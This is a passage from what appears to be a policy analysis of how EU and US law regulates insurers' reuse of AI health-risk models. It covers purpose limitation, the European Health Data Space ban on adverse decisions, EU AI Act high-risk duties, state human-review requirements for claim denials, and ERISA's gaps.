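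One proposal would let people train, use or transfer a model only "for the purposes for which the training data was collected". They would have to prove what those purposes were before training on a data set. Developers would also have to assess, before training, how others might misuse the model, and enter it in a public register if they found a high-risk possibility. They would need the regulator's permission to publish the weights of such a model. The regulator could instead require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers, answers queries and can refuse users such as insurers.

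This approach addresses the weakness of deleting scores most directly, because it covers the model and the training data as well as the output. But it would be difficult to enforce. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that an insurer could build the depression model into a larger pricing model that never displays a diagnosis. An inspector would have to find the depression model inside the pricing model.

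In the interview, Ruschemeier argued that models are easier to regulate than data sets because they need infrastructure and can't be built everywhere. That is true of large AI models but not of most risk scores. Hello Baby's weights, for example, would fit on a page. She also acknowledged that European constitutions protect freedom by default, so a legislature that wants to restrict anonymised data has to show a specific potential for harm.

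The other objection is that reuse is often good. Biega and Finck mention recordings from voice-operated devices, which researchers might use to predict speakers' health. Claims data are a more important case, since insurers collect them to pay medical bills. Read literally, the proposal would forbid using them to train either the care manager's model or the underwriter's. In places Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier ask only that purposes be "compatible", which would allow the care manager's model, but then someone has to judge compatibility case by case, as under the GDPR.

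A rule that blocks only the harmful reuses would avoid much of this difficulty. Its drafters would have to name those uses in advance.

### Banning decisions against the person

The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to use health records from across the EU for purposes such as research, education and training AI. It prohibits them from using the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data. They also may not use it to refuse people insurance or credit, raise their premiums or offer them worse terms.

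This rule comes closer than any other here to separating supportive from exclusionary use, because it depends on whether the decision goes against the person. It is much more precise than the permitted purposes, which Ruschemeier described to heise online as very broad.

It has three limits. It covers only data that users obtain through the new system, so it doesn't stop an insurer from using its own claims files. Users can also take anonymised results away, and Ruschemeier said it was unclear how anyone would control what happens to them. The main ban protects only people whose own data the user holds. If researchers trained the depression model on this data and an insurer applied it to a stranger's voice, the insurer could argue that it hadn't used anyone's own health records against them. People will be able to opt out of having their data used this way, but their opting out can't protect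 the stranger.

The Regulation took effect in March 2025, but there has been nothing to enforce yet because most of the rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029. The rules for some data, including genetic data, apply from 2031.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets insurers price by health if certain requirements are met. It classifies AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Insurers using them must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, a duty that mostly doesn't apply to private employers.

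Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends largely on its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". An insurer that bought a model for care management and began pricing life policies with it would change that purpose. It would then take on the provider's duties and have to show that the system met the high-risk requirements. This doesn't make changing the use of a score illegal, but it does make it expensive, which adds to k, the cost of excluding someone in the payoff model.

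Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticised the Act before its final text was public. They objected that providers describe their own purposes, that a provider could decide its system was not high-risk, and that selling a model to somebody else triggers no duty. The final Act partly answers the second objection, since providers can't exempt a system on the high-risk list if it profiles individuals, but the other two objections still apply.

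The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. The Act lets people complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of a decision that a high-risk system influenced, but anyone seeking compensation has to use other laws.

### A human must sign the refusal

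American lawmakers have concentrated on insurers' use of AI to refuse care. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) found that almost all the state laws focus on utilisation review, in which an insurer decides whether a patient's care is medically necessary. Nine states had such laws in April, according to Digital Health Insights. Four passed them in 2025, including Arizona, whose law requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer refuses it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted six new state laws on insurers' use of AI by the middle of 2026.

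The laws differ somewhat in what they require of the human reviewer. In Washington, since 11 June 2026, only a licensed physician or other health professional may refuse a request on medical grounds, and the reviewer must evaluate the specific clinical issues, according to National Law Review. In Iowa, AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request, and refusals must name the criteria used, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a review involving a clinical peer, whose judgement the AI may not override, but insurers need not tell patients that they use AI, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

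These rules do apply to the decision, but a doctor can comply by signing refusals with little review. A doctor who has to deal with 400 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and the insurer can still say that a human made every one. UnitedHealth already says in its court case that only doctors refuse cover, so by its own account a basic human-review rule would change nothing. Such a rule also would not apply to the forecast that its staff use to time their reviews.

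Rules about the tool itself may do more. KFF reports that California requires insurers to check their tools' accuracy periodically and revise them, that Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time, and that Alabama requires decisions to rest on the patient's own clinical history. Maryland is among the states that bar reviewers from using patient data beyond its intended purpose, a limited example of purpose limitation in American law. An inspector with access to a tool's records could compare refusal rates before and after the insurer adopted it, which an individual patient can't do.

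Federal rules for private Medicare plans are similar. Since 2023 a plan may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review refusals based on medical necessity. The Trump administration did not finalise a 2024 proposal on bias in these plans' AI. In traditional Medicare, the government is testing AI in six states, where contractors use it to help decide whether to approve certain services in advance.

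The biggest gap is in employers' plans. Most American workers insured through their jobs are in plans that the employer funds itself, and a 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts those plans from most state insurance laws. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software reviews a claim.

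Employees can sue under ERISA, but Monahan (2026) calls its remedies "notoriously limited" in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva. A plan that wrongly refuses a $3,000 treatment and loses in court generally owes the $3,000 and perhaps the patient's legal fees. It pays nothing for the harm the delay caused. When most patients never sue, a plan still profits from refusing too many claims.

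Government enforcement can change that calculation, but there has been little of it. KFF describes one Labor Department case against a large claims administrator that had allegedly refused claims in bulk without looking at each one. The company settled and paid into a fund for the affected patients. The case didn't necessarily involve AI, which suggests that enforcing the existing duty to review claims individually may be as useful as a new AI law. KFF also mentions a suggestion that the FDA review coverage algorithms before insurers use them, as it does AI in medical devices.

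In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and his administration has since asked Congress to override many of them. The proposal would leave general consumer protection laws in place, but it is unclear whether it would do the same for rules on AI refusals.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court put enforcement on hold. In May the legislature replaced the law with a much narrower one. According to Manatt Health, the new version drops the duty of reasonable care and exempts most activities of organisations that HIPAA covers. For health insurers, that exemption relies on a privacy rule that permits them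 to use a prediction both to have a nurse call a patient and to set prices in underwriting. Colorado did pass a separate law, effective in January 2027, that bars refusals made by AI alone.

States have more freedom to set rules for government employees' health plans, because ERISA does not cover those plans. Washington's law applies to its public employees' plans, and in September 2026 Connecticut announced rules on insurers' use of AI in its state employees' plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A state that pays for the insurance can make such rules a condition of the contract and switch insurers if they are broken.
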